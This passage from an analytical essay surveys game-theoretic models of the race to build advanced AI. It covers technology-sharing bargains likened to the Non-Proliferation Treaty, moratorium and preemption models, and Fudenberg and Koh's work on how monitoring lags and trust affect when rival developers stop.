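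Stafford and Trager acknowledge this evidence, but point out Fuhrmann's other finding that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. They also cite *Supply to Deny*, in which Gibbons (2019) found that most major suppliers began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, and that the offer of technology persuaded countries to join. So help may make a bomb easier to build while the conditions attached to it make a country less likely to try. Help without conditions, which was common before 1974, only makes a bomb easier to build, and it isn't the bargain in the model. Countries that already wanted a bomb also had more reason to seek help, so some of the correlation Fuhrmann found may not be due to the help.

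*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to acquire them if they did. An energy programme attracts scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. This doesn't directly contradict Fuhrmann, because having power reactors is different from receiving foreign help. Miller attributes these restraints largely to deliberate policies by governments that feared proliferation, so a similar bargain over AI would need its own inspections and sanctions.

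The treaty also leaves its members able to resume the race, as the model requires. Volpe (2017) notes that it doesn't ban enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel under monitoring, although both can produce material for a bomb. Stafford and Trager quote a 2004 United Nations report that at least 40 countries could build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice. In their model, this ability makes the leaders keep their promises, but it would be very dangerous if the treaty collapsed.

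The analogy with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weakest on the race to be first. Five countries already had nuclear weapons when the treaty was agreed, so nobody was still competing to be first. Some of the countries that agreed not to build them also had an ally's nuclear protection, and an AI laggard might not get anything similar. The treaty is also under strain. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), its members failed for the third conference in a row to agree on a final document. Iran objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. A country that fears such attacks may doubt that restraint will protect its civilian programme.

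### What could an AI leader share?

Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. If a leader released training methods that were always two years old, its rival would stay about two years behind, but the rival's capabilities would keep rising. If AI systems above a certain capability level can help people make biological weapons, this arrangement only delays when the rival reaches that level. The model leaves this problem out by assuming that shared technology is safe in the rival's hands. That assumption is reasonable for design flaws the leader has already fixed, but not for deliberate misuse.

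Sharing too much could also remove an existing restraint. In the later model by Stafford and colleagues, if the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

A leader could avoid most of these dangers by sharing the products of AI, such as new medicines, or by letting the laggard use its models over the internet without seeing how they work. Stafford and Trager mention such access as another way to compensate a laggard. But it has the same weakness as money, because the laggard learns little about building such systems and falls further behind, until the leader can end the arrangement without fear of a race.

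Sharing safety research has a similar drawback. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the risks that cooperation on safety research will advance capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. Even if a leader could avoid these risks, safety techniques alone wouldn't keep the laggard close enough to threaten a race. The things that are safest to share therefore give the leader the least reason to keep its promise.

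A laggard might also preserve its threat by keeping its researchers and data centres and using them for permitted work. Its distance behind the leader would then be a poor guide to how quickly it could catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a simulation of agreements to restrain AI development, separates two measures of a lead: how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. A laggard with a lot of computing power could be two years behind by the first measure and only six months by the second. But the leader would need to be able to tell permitted work from forbidden work in the same data centre.

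An intermediary could give developers a different reason to comply. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that arranges for laboratories to share computing power and data, and shuts out any laboratory that tries to bypass it. Because sharing speeds up progress, the broker charges a fee set to cover the added risk of catastrophe. The proposal assumes that laboratories find direct deals expensive to arrange and verify, and that they gain much more from sharing than they pay in fees.

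Any long-running exchange of technology for restraint becomes harder to sustain if developers know how much work remains. In Stafford and Trager's model, every discovery has the same chance of being the last, so the deal's expected remaining length never changes. If both sides knew that transformative AI was two discoveries away, the laggard would have almost nothing left to gain from sharing, and would have to either race at once or accept defeat. If AI developers can one day forecast the remaining work, as American officials could with the atomic bomb by 1942, a deal that had held for years could fail just before the most dangerous step.

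## When does it pay a developer to halt while others continue?

Without a deal of that kind, a developer must decide alone whether to halt. Halting alone isn't worthwhile in the two-developer payoff table, but the table leaves out some things that could change that. A developer that waits might learn to use the technology safely and still win, and its restraint might lead rivals to slow down.

### Waiting to understand the technology

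Stafford and colleagues model two states that decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and has a fixed chance of rising a level each period. At level 3, a state can deploy without risk. At level 2, it can deploy either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. At level 1, it can deploy only the weaker version, which it understands poorly. Deployment may win the race, cause a disaster, or do neither, in which case the race continues.

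A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e (enmity) is between 0 and 1. If there is a disaster, every state's payoff is −1. Enmity here measures how bad losing is compared with disaster.

Suppose that deploying the weaker version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race. For a state at level 2, this is made up of a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster. For a state at level 1, the chances are 3 percent for winning and 11 percent for disaster. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a level. The powerful version is a bad choice at these values because it has an 11 percent risk of disaster, even though it has a 25 percent chance of ending the race.

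If both states are at level 2 and both wait, each is equally likely to master the technology first, so each expects to lose e/2. Deploying the weaker version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, which reduces a state's expected loss by 0.07e, but it adds a 1 percent risk of disaster. Waiting is therefore better only if e is below about 0.14.

A laggard at level 1 has more to fear from deploying but less to gain from waiting, since it will probably lose the race. At e = 0.9, it loses about 0.88 on average by waiting. A 14 percent chance of ending the race is therefore worth about 0.12 to it, slightly more than the 0.11 it expects to lose from the risk of disaster. The table shows what the model implies at three levels of enmity.

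| Enmity | Laggard at level 1 | Leader at level 2 | Two states tied at level 2 | Risk of disaster with a gap | Risk of disaster when tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | Waits | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Waits | Deploys weaker version | Both deploy weaker version | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Deploys | Deploys weaker version | Both deploy weaker version | 41% | 7% |

At high enmity, the risk falls sharply if the laggard catches up, because it can deploy the same technology more safely. The laggard's ability also matters. If its deployment had only a 12 percent chance of ending the race, with the same 11 percent risk of disaster, it would wait even at e = 0.9. Stafford and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the risks and the rate of progress, a gap is more dangerous than a tie only if e multiplied by the chance that the weaker version ends the race exceeds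 a threshold. At moderate values the tie is more dangerous, though in the example the difference is too small to show in the table.

Risk compensation can end this waiting. In one of the paper's examples, with e = 0.3, the leader and the laggard both wait if the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have. A finding that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy instead of waiting. The leader waits partly because it expects both states to be cautious if the laggard catches up, which makes losing its lead less harmful.

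A state that waits in this model is still trying to win, since it may be the first to reach level 3. Stafford and colleagues find largely similar results in a version where even the highest level carries risk. But they suspect that more competitors would weaken the case for waiting, because each would be less likely to master the technology first.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Developers may race even if winning has a negative expected value. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the industry splits into more firms, more of its resources go to speed and a disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, the expected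 value of achieving AGI is negative, but the firms still race.

Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the developer that deploys it first, provided there is no disaster, and nothing to the other developer. Deploying it costs 10 and has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each developer loses 500. A developer that deploys expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30. If it halts and its rival deploys, it expects −100. Deploying therefore leaves it 70 better off than halting, although it would do better still if neither deployed.

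*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, builds a model of deployment on this comparison. If π is the probability that the technology is safe, V its value, I the cost of deploying it, D each side's loss in a disaster and S the loser's share of the value, the payoffs are

- for the first to deploy, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other, SπV − (1 − π)D.

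The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Being first is better whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], which is 12.5 in the example. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which is 137.5. The range between these values is the paper's "suicide region". If D doubles to 1,000, the second threshold rises to 262.5 while the first stays the same, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

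This is why a warning shot does little to make developers halt in this model unless it changes the payoffs. In the example, a developer would accept coming second only if the loser received about 44 percent of AGI's value. Alternatively, a regulator could impose a liability of 350 only on the developer whose system fails. The paper proposes making developers post such sums before deployment, since a court could hardly collect them after a catastrophe.

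The cancellation is exact only if the two developers are equally safe. Suppose instead that a developer thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. Its advantage from deploying first rises from 70 to 120, and doubling D raises it to 170. The paper calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it gives the developers most worried about disaster the strongest motive to deploy first.

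The formula also applies when a developer thinks its rival is safer, a case the paper doesn't examine. If the developer gives its rival an 80 percent chance of deploying safely and itself 70 percent, its advantage from going first is only 10. When D doubles, it prefers to let the rival deploy. The prospect of a severe enough disaster can therefore deter a developer that believes its rival is more careful, though few AI companies seem likely to believe this about their competitors.

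### When a state would choose a moratorium

In May 2026, five months after the preemption paper, Roussel and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant field) could be in the interest of each of two rival states, even if neither cares about the other.

Safety and payoffs work much as they do in the one-shot race models. A racing state has a safety level of s = 0.85 and a pausing state a level of 1, which costs it 0.15 in performance. The winner's advantage, W, plays the part of enmity. C is the loss from disaster, so at C = 5 a disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good. A state pauses even though its rival is racing if

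C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1] × (1 − P) − 1,

where P is its chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and σ is uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formula it measures how much luck affects who wins, so it is the inverse of decisiveness in the one-shot race models.

The table gives the values of C at which each state would pause alone. The leader in the last two columns is ahead by 0.2, a little more than the performance a state gains by racing.

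| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Evenly matched states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 11.2 |

A leader is far more willing to pause alone than a laggard is. In the first row, pausing reduces the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but it also reduces the risk of disaster from 15 to about 6 percent, because the leader will probably still win and do so safely. If one of two evenly matched states pauses, its chance of winning falls further, from 50 to 18 percent, and the risk falls less, from 15 to 12 percent.

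States are more willing to pause if their rival pauses too. In the first row, evenly matched states need a C of only 1.6 to keep to a mutual pause. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. When the gap is 0.2, the laggard joins the leader's pause only if C is at least 3.6. At C = 2, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

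### Why the two papers disagree

In both the preemption paper and the moratorium paper, developers have less reason to race if the loser gets a larger share of the benefits. Both also allow disaster to be far worse than losing. But the severity of the disaster decides the outcome in one model and has no effect in the other, mainly because the models differ on what happens to a player that holds back.

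In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing AI carefully, so it can still build superintelligence and win. Each time it beats a reckless rival, it prevents a possible disaster. In the preemption model, a developer that holds back doesn't prevent a disaster, because its rival deploys instead.

Suppose we change one assumption in the moratorium model, so that a pausing state has no chance of winning. This seems likely if the state really stops work while its rival continues. Racing is then better than pausing by 0.85 × P × W. The cost of disaster, C, again does not affect the choice, and no state that could win by racing would pause alone. The moratorium paper's result about pausing alone is therefore better evidence for slow, careful development by a leader than for a complete halt.

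The preemption paper makes its own questionable assumption, that the rival will deploy. In the earlier example, both developers get 0 if neither deploys, which is better than the −30 from going first. If each were sure that the other would wait, both would wait. The paper assumes by default that the rival will accelerate, on the grounds that the race is already under way. It contrasts this with a model by RAND, an American research organisation, in which states choose whether to accelerate at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control of AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

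One reason to treat the race as already under way is that a plan to wait can unravel. If both developers know that deployment will become worthwhile next year, each has a reason to deploy slightly before the other, and then slightly before that. The situation is different if both have good evidence that neither will deploy soon. Even in the preemption paper, a leader can put safety first if reliable monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. But when the laggard sees that the leader is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

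The capability gap and uncertainty account for the rest of the disagreement. The main preemption model has two identical developers, so neither has a strong lead that would let it pause. In its comparison, the first to deploy is also certain to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, luck decides some races, which makes a small gain in speed less valuable. When σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 in that model, the value of C at which evenly matched states would pause alone falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

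Nobody knows what value of C governments would put into these formulas. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, but argue that it is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. None of this evidence measures how much worse than defeat a government thinks a disaster would be, which the model requires. Even where polls show that most people think AI threatens humanity and the government funds a safety institute, that government could still consider losing to its rival nearly as bad as a disaster.

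### Do rivals slow down too?

A developer might also halt to influence its rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm sometimes benefits from committing to slower, safer development because its competitors then slow down too. The commitment has to be credible, since rivals would have no reason to plan for a slower race if the firm could quietly return to full speed. The same reasoning may explain why companies that are racing also ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

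Gan finds that rivals don't always respond this way. When one of the laboratories competing for Gan's commercial prize slows slightly, its rivals' chances of winning rise, with two opposite effects. Their extra speed may now change their chances by more, which encourages them to hurry. But they also have more to lose in a disaster, which encourages them to be careful. If N equally advanced laboratories are competing, the second effect is larger when the prize is worth more than

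N(N − 2) × B,

where B is again the value of each laboratory's business.

If one of two laboratories holds back, the other slows down for any prize. With three laboratories, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 3B, and with five, only if it is worth more than 15B. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A large prize makes the race faster to begin with, but it also makes rivals more likely to slow down when one laboratory holds back.

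Gan sets the prize at exactly 3B, so the other two laboratories respond to a larger slowdown but not to a very small one. The table shows what happens when one laboratory cuts its research share below the 50 percent it has in Gan's original race, where the risk is 75 percent.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one is restrained | Risk if the same limit binds all three | Share of the common rule's risk reduction |
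|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

One laboratory's restraint therefore reduces the risk by less than a third as much as the same limit would if it bound everyone. Most of that reduction comes from the laboratory's own cut in research. If it cut its research to 0.06 percent and its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the risk would be about 61 percent. The rivals' response lowers the risk by only about another 4 percentage points. Gan assumes that the leading laboratory creates a third of the danger. If it created most of the danger, restraint by the leader would reduce the risk more, and restraint by a laggard would reduce it less.

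Gan doesn't report whether restraint would benefit the laboratory that adopts it, but this can be calculated from the model's formulas. Cutting research from 50 to 5 percent would lower the laboratory's expected payoff by only about 4 percent, because the lower risk of disaster makes up for most of its lost chance of winning the prize. Cutting to 0.06 percent would lower its expected payoff by about a fifth and more than double each rival's. If the same limit applied to all three laboratories, each one's expected payoff would be more than three times what it is from racing.

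## Will rivals stop for good if each is slow to see the other stop?

A developer that would not halt alone may be willing to halt if its rivals do. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange, then work out how far two such firms would push a dangerous technology without an enforceable agreement. That depends on how soon each firm learns that the other has stopped and whether it believes the other would ever stop.

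### How far the race goes when each firm can see the other

The two firms start with the same technology, and each advances by one unit a year until it stops for good. Only the leading firm's development creates danger, so the danger lasts until both have stopped. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, unless a disaster ends them. In the first case, each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

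A firm whose rival has stopped should stop too once the chance of disaster from another month of development reaches the percentage by which that month would raise its profits. Suppose another month would permanently raise the firm's profits by 3 percent but carry a 2 percent chance of losing them all. The firm should continue. If the chance of disaster were 5 percent, it should stop.

This gives an upper limit on the race, which is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if the rival stayed there for good. Suppose both firms have reached this point. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because its rival will now stay where it is. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race, and the danger, by stopping. A firm that continues can at best hope that its rival stays where it is, because a rival that advances takes away profits and may prolong the danger. Even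 then the firm would do better to stop, so neither goes any further.

The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a monopolist. They assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage by which a firm's profits grow when it advances. The last firm still advancing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist, so it goes at least as far. The two firms can't stop together before the lower limit either, because a firm that expected its rival to stop there would gain by continuing alone.

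One of their examples puts numbers on these limits. Each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with the firm's own technology at rate β. A second number, γ, measures rivalry, or how much a lead increases a firm's share. At γ = 0 the firms always split the market evenly, whereas at γ = 1 a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73 percent of it. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. When the firms are level, advancing raises a firm's profits at rate β through the larger prize and γ/2 through the larger share. Setting the sum equal to the hazard gives the upper limit:

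T = (1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀].

With β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, the upper and lower limits without rivalry are both 2.5 × ln(1.5), or about 1.0. At γ = 1, the upper limit is 2.5 × ln(4), or about 3.5, and the lower limit is about 1.9. The cumulative chance of disaster is 22 percent for firms that stop at 1.0 and 78 percent for firms that stop at 3.5.

The firms gain nothing from the extra distance. While they remain level, each has half the market whatever γ is, so they share only the benefit of the prize's growth, and they would both do best to stop together at 1.0. The table gives the payoffs at γ = 1 as multiples of a firm's initial annual profit, calculated from the model's formulas with a 10 percent discount rate.

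| When the firms stop | Payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 1.0 | 10.5 each | 22% |
| One at 1.0, the other at 2.3 | 3.8 for the first to stop, 14.1 for the second | 54% |
| Both at 3.5 | 7.3 each | 78% |

If one firm stops at 1.0, the other does best to continue to 2.3, so the two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma at 1.0. A firm that stops doesn't know that its rival will also stop immediately until 3.5. By then, each firm expects less than the 10 it would have had by stopping at the beginning. If these firms can see each other perfectly, they are certain to stop, but not necessarily early.

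With these numbers, if γ is above about 1.8, there is an equilibrium in which one firm stops early and lets the other go ahead. In such a steep contest, a firm with a large lead already has most of the market and little more to gain, so it stops sooner than it would against a close rival. The firm that stopped first loses market share but faces less danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees the other stop, then in every equilibrium either both firms stop at the upper limit, or they stop at different times and the race ends before reaching it.

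The guarantee also requires the hazard to eventually exceed the growth in profits. If the hazard in this example stayed at 0.2, it would never reach the 0.8 that firms that are level gain from advancing at γ = 1. There would then be no upper limit, however well the firms could see each other.

### When news of a stop arrives late

In practice, a rival may take time to learn that a developer has stopped. It hears an announcement at once but may not believe it until it has evidence that the developer's large training runs have ended. The model represents this monitoring lag as a random delay. Conclusive news of a stop arrives at a rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω years. Until then, a firm can't tell whether its rival has stopped or is still racing.

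If a firm stops first, its rival keeps advancing and taking its profits during the lag, and the danger continues. To measure these effects, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler example in which a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β (a new use of the letter). The hazard is constant at λ and greater than α, so each firm would stop now if it knew the other had stopped. With a discount rate r of 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the payoffs in multiples of current annual profit are as follows.

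- If both stop now, each gets 1/r, or 10.
- If both race forever, each gets 1/(r + λ − α + β), or about 1.18. Profits grow by a net 0.25 a year, but disaster is certain to end them sooner or later.
- If one stops and its rival never finds out, the one that stopped gets 1/(r + λ + β), or about 0.74.
- If one stops and its rival finds out at rate ω, then stops too, the first to stop gets 0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35).

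(These values break one condition stated for the example, that r be greater than α − β, but the payoffs are still finite because of the hazard.)

Stopping first is better than racing forever when the fourth payoff is greater than 1.18. This happens when ω is above

rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

Below this rate, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, which makes disaster certain. Neither firm wants to stop alone, because the other would probably find out too late. Stopping together at once is also an equilibrium, so slow detection makes endless racing possible but not inevitable.

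At a rate of 1/15, the rival takes an average of 15 years to learn about the stop, and it has only a one in 16 chance of learning before a disaster. That small chance is enough to make stopping worthwhile for the firm, because a joint stop is worth 10 to it and racing is worth only 1.18.

A greater hazard makes it easier for a firm to stop first. If the hazard were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 1/15 to 1/35. This is because a firm that races forever faces the hazard forever, while one that stops faces it only until its rival finds out and stops too. A bigger gain from advancing raises the threshold, as does a higher discount rate, because the benefits of a joint stop come later.

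### Who stops first?

Above the threshold, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second, because the second firm keeps advancing until it learns that the first has stopped, and so ends up ahead. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which each side holds out hoping the other will give up first. Holding out pushes the technology past the point at which both firms would have stopped if each could see right away when the other stopped.

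Fast detection limits this overshoot because it shrinks the advantage of stopping second. In the example, at a detection rate of 10 (an average lag of about five weeks), the second firm to stop gets a payoff about 0.63 higher than the first. Each year that both firms keep racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5, so the advantage is worth only about a month of joint delay. At a rate of 100, the advantage falls to 0.07, which is worth less than four days. The advantage shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag while the yearly loss from racing stays the same, so firms are willing to hold out for less time.

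Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to derive a limit on the average overshoot in every equilibrium. The limit holds under a condition that excludes cases where the hazard grows without bound or a rival's progress eventually stops hurting the other firm. In the example, both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other, so any racing counts as overshoot. The formula gives the following limits for this example.

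| Average monitoring lag | Largest possible average overshoot | Largest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 5 months | 35% |
| One day | 15 days | 4% |

These are worst cases, and firms might do much better. But the formula gives no limit when the average lag is longer than about 20 days. With a lag between 20 days and 15 years, both firms are certain to stop eventually unless a disaster comes first, but the proof doesn't show that they stop soon. With a hazard of 1 a year, even a few months' delay matters. A government that wanted firms to stop promptly would need much faster monitoring than one that only wanted to rule out an endless race.

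### What if the rival might never stop?

So far, each firm knows that its rival will respond rationally to news of a stop. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that the rival might be a "crazy type" that races forever whatever happens. Each firm is rational with probability p, independently of the other, and knows only its own type. The odds that the rival is rational, p/(1 − p), measure how much each firm trusts the other.

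A developer could ignore its rival's stop without being crazy in the ordinary sense. It would do so if it believed the danger was negligible, and a government might do so if it thought losing the race was as bad as a disaster. The evidence of danger discussed earlier could therefore increase trust, if it convinced both developers and each knew the other was convinced.

Rational firms can end the race either by stopping simultaneously, each expecting a rational rival to do the same, or by one stopping first and waiting for the other to follow. Detecting a rival's stop faster makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also gives firms less reason to stop simultaneously. A firm that expects its rival to stop today can keep racing until it has confirmation, and faster detection makes that wait less dangerous. If both firms reason this way, neither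 stops.

The following table shows both effects at odds of 0.09, or about an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational. The other numbers are the same as before. The last two columns assume that a rational rival stops now.

| Detection rate | Average lag | Both race until disaster | Stop first | Stop at the same time as a rational rival | Race until news that the rival has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
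| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 1.18 | 0.88 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 4 months | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.51 | 1.79 |

At a rate of 0.3, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop now should stop too, because stopping yields 1.51 and not stopping yields 1.45. Simultaneous stopping is therefore an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, because neither firm wants to stop first. At a rate of 1, waiting for confirmation is better than stopping simultaneously, and racing is still better than stopping first, so every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At a rate of 3, stopping first is better than racing forever, so a rational firm no longer needs its rival to stop at the same moment.

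With these odds, firms can stop simultaneously only if the average detection lag is longer than about 2.3 years (a detection rate below about 0.43 per year). Stopping first is worthwhile only if the lag is shorter than about 6.7 months (a rate above about 1.79 per year). Between those two lags, the firms are certain to race. Cutting the lag from three years to one would therefore make matters worse, whereas cutting it to three months could help.

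More generally, there are three zones of trust. When trust is low, every equilibrium is an endless race. At intermediate levels, rational firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected an endless race would do better to stop first. As detection gets faster, the low and high zones expand until the intermediate zone disappears. In the example, this happens at a detection rate of about 0.91.

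Even in the high zone, two rational firms may race until disaster because each may keep waiting for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that the probability of this is at most the square of the ratio of two odds that the rival is rational, namely the odds needed to make stopping first worthwhile divided by the actual odds. At a detection rate of 3, stopping first requires odds of about 0.073, so with actual odds of 0.09 the limit is 66 percent, which is weak. Immediate detection would lower it only to 30 percent. More trust has a bigger effect. With immediate detection and odds of 0.5, or a one in three chance that the rival is rational, the limit is about 1 percent.

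The danger also depends on whether firms stop together or one after the other. If two rational firms stop simultaneously, the hazard disappears at once. If one stops first and the detection rate is 3, there is a one in four chance of disaster before the other finds out. The safest outcome for two rational firms is therefore the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, which exists when news is slow. But when news is slow, they could just as easily end up in the equilibrium in which both race.

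### Is that much distrust realistic?

The example with odds of 0.09 shows that faster detection can do harm, but it describes a nearly hopeless situation. If each firm has only an 8 percent chance of being rational, the chance that both are is less than 1 percent. In almost every case, at least one firm races on and disaster follows whatever the other does. The quality of monitoring can change the outcome only in the remaining cases.

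With the same payoffs, faster detection can turn an intermediate zone into a low one only if firms think the chance that their rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 percent. If they think the chance is higher, faster detection moves them directly from the intermediate zone to the high one. At 50 percent, for example, stopping first becomes worthwhile once the detection rate reaches 0.14, which means a firm takes about seven years on average to see that its rival has stopped.

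The range is so low because racing in the example is terrible and a joint stop is wonderful, so even a slim chance that the rival will respond is worth taking. A milder danger can move the range to more ordinary levels of trust. If the hazard is 0.2, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 0.15, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate 0.1, the same formulas put the range between about 43 and 54 percent. At 50 percent trust, simultaneous stopping works if the average lag is longer than about 5.5 years, and stopping first is worthwhile if the lag is shorter than about 3.8 years. The harmful range is then at a believable level of trust, but at much longer lags than a serious monitoring scheme would aim for.

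A good monitoring scheme therefore seems unlikely to do harm by being too fast. A partial scheme is more worrying, because it gives firms a reason to wait for confirmation without making them confident that anyone will respond to a stop in time. Firms might avoid this by agreeing who will stop first, so that they don't have to act at the same moment. The first firm to stop would need to trust its rival enough and be willing to end up behind.

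### Which assumptions carry the results?

The model has two identical firms, but the upper limit holds for any number of identical firms if each immediately sees when another stops. If all but one have stopped at the limit, the last one stops too. The last two can therefore rely on each other to stop, and the same reasoning extends step by step to the whole group. Trust is harder to extend to more firms, because the hazard continues if even one keeps going. If each of four rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only 66 percent.

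Differences between the firms would weaken the result even when each sees the other stop immediately. The result depends on a firm at the upper limit stopping as soon as its rival does. A firm with more to gain from advancing, or less to lose from a disaster, would not stop then, so its more cautious rival would have less reason to stop. The model also assumes that the firms start with equal capability, so it leaves out the effects of an initial gap. In the one-shot race models, such a gap could make a race either safer or more dangerous.

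The model also assumes that only the leading firm's technology creates danger, so when one of two level firms stops, the other faces exactly the same hazard as before. If each firm's work added to the danger, one firm's exit would make it safer for the other to continue. In the first version of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that stopping first might then embolden the remaining firm. The later version proves that the upper limit in this case depends on the hazard from a single firm. In the contest example at γ = 1, if each firm created half of the hazard, the limit would rise from 3.5 to 5.2.

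The model also assumes that firms know how the hazard rises with technology, although they don't know when disaster will strike. This may be its least realistic assumption, since developers disagree widely about the danger of AI. If both firms believed the hazard was half its true level, they could again race to 5.2, and the true chance of disaster would be 97 percent instead of 78 percent. Roughly speaking, the model shows where firms would stop given their beliefs, which could be wrong.

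The results change most if danger remains after everyone stops, as it would if existing systems could still cause a disaster. A firm then faces the current hazard whether it stops or not, so it cares only about how much further development would *increase* the hazard. The firms' upper limit becomes the point where the growth rate of profits falls to

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the contest example this ratio can never exceed 0.4, while level firms at γ = 1 gain 0.8 from advancing, so the upper limit disappears.

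If the hazard persists after firms stop, a severe hazard that had stopped rising would not make anyone stop. Extra danger can even prolong the race. In the contest example without rivalry, the upper limit is still 1.0, but adding 0.1 to the hazard at every level of technology raises the limit to 2.7. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, since firms that already expect a disaster have less future profit to protect. In the main model, where stopping ends the danger, a higher hazard always lowers the upper limit. The effect of alarming evidence on how soon firms stop may therefore depend on whether it concerns the next system or the ones they already have.

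Finally, Fudenberg and Koh assume that no firm can restart, arguing that a firm that stops may find it too costly to rebuild its teams, infrastructure and organisation. This is plausible for a company that dismisses its researchers and sells its data centres, but less so for one that only cancels its next training run. If a firm could resume, its rival could no longer assume it had stopped for good, and the reasoning behind the upper limit would fail. The threat of resuming could then support a joint halt well before the limit, but it could also keep the firms racing beyond it, because a firm that stopped could not count on its rival to stay stopped. Fudenberg and Koh consider reversible halts in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

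## Can rivals keep to a slower pace without a regulator?

Fudenberg and Koh released *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September 2026, days after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. They study when two firms that care only about profit, and can change speed at any time, would keep each other to a safe pace. The answer depends mainly on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety and how long a firm can hide what it has built.

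### What a firm gains by going faster

In the model, a racing firm moves at speed 1 and the safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g. While the leading firm is above the threshold, the hazard of a disaster that would end both firms' profits is either constant or grows with the firm's distance above it.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability A′, earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βA′).

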